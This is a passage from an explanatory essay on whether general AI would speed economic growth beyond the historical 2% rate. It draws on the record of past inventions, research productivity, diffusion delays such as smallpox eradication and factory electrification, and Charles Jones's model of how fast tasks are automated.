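Defenders of general AI can reply that people supplied the general intelligence each time. When Bosch's reactor failed unexpectedly, he ruled out nitrogen, the cause he first suspected, and solved the problem with knowledge from another field. Hundreds of scientists worked on the project with him. Similarly, people had to redesign factories around the motor.

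Advocates of narrow tools can accept all of this, because they propose that people keep doing the thinking. The reply is a problem for them only if people think too slowly, and the best evidence that they do is the long-run record of growth. Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) puts American growth at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) explains that electric power, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate.

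That growth has made Americans about 20 times richer, but it has been far slower than the "compressed 21st century" that Amodei predicts for biology. Fitting a century of 2% growth into ten years would require the whole economy to grow by about 22% a year. No narrow technology has ever produced growth close to that rate in a country already among the richest.

One explanation for the steady 2% is that new ideas keep getting harder to find, so each great invention only keeps growth from slowing. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* cites the example of computer chips. Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years now takes 18 times as much research as it did in 1971. If they are right, sustaining growth requires ever more researchers, and general AI could supply more of them than any human population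 could.

Income is also a poor measure of the benefits that people most want from AI. American life expectancy rose from about 47 years in 1900 to about 77 in 2000, thanks partly to vaccines, clean water and antibiotics. Growth figures miss most of the value of that gain. But the gain took a century, so the health record doesn't show that narrow technologies can compress a century of progress into a much shorter time either.

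### Whether general AI would spread faster

Much of the delay in eradicating smallpox came after the vaccine was invented. Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. The final worldwide campaign took only ten years. It had better vaccines and better ways of tracing outbreaks, but it mainly required governments to organise and pay for it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish three stages that move at different speeds: inventing new AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. They expect the economic and social effects to take decades, as with electricity, because each stage has its own speed limit. If they are right, a general system's discoveries would face the same delays in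 product development and adoption as any others.

Some economists also doubt that a shortage of ideas is holding growth back. According to the Economic Innovation Group, Teresa Fort and colleagues examined four decades of data on American companies and found that they get at least as many ideas from each dollar of research as they used to, and that those ideas still help them grow. Something else has been slowing all companies down. The researchers don't identify it, but the Economic Innovation Group suggests that ideas may now spread more slowly from the leading firms to the rest. If so, millions of artificial geniuses could produce far more ideas without causing an economic boom.

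People who expect fast change answer that general AI would also speed up adoption. A reader of the Economic Innovation Group's article pointed out that one AI can pass everything it has learned to another in seconds by copying its *weights*, the numbers that store this learning. In the 1920s every factory needed engineers who understood the new layouts, whereas a general AI could give every company the same expertise at once. It could also use a company's existing software and documents, so adopting it might not require anything like a new factory building.

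Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) traces its disagreement with Charles Jones to how general AI systems will be. In Jones's model, machines take over about 2% of the remaining human tasks each year, a rate based on a century of data. At that rate, automating half of the tasks takes 34 years and automating 90% takes 114. At 20% a year, the same steps would take about 3 and 10 years. The historical rate comes from a period when people had to invent or adapt a machine for each new task. A system that could learn most tasks by itself would break that pattern, but a growing collection of narrow tools probably would not.

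Faster adoption has some precedent. According to official figures, China's income per person grew by more than 8% a year for three decades after 1980, enough to make people ten times richer. This growth came largely from adopting technology that already existed elsewhere. A large economy can therefore reorganise itself much faster than one growing at 2% a year, though still not fast enough for a compressed century.

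The size of the improvement also affects how soon owners switch. In the factory example, the owner kept the steam engine because switching would have raised the cost of each item from $10 to $11. If the total cost per item with electricity had been $9, replacing the engine at once would have saved money. A general AI that improved products or cut costs much more than past inventions did could therefore lead owners to replace old equipment before it wore out. It would have less effect on delays from laws, clinical trials or public consent.

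So far, people have adopted AI very quickly but have reorganised their work around it more slowly. ChatGPT reached about 100 million users within roughly two months of its release in 2022, but most added it to jobs that otherwise stayed the same, much as factory owners first attached electric motors to their old shafts. The doubling that METR measured at Anthropic suggests one company can reorganise within a year or two. But Anthropic is a young software company whose staff build the technology, and reorganising a hospital or a steelworks will be much harder.
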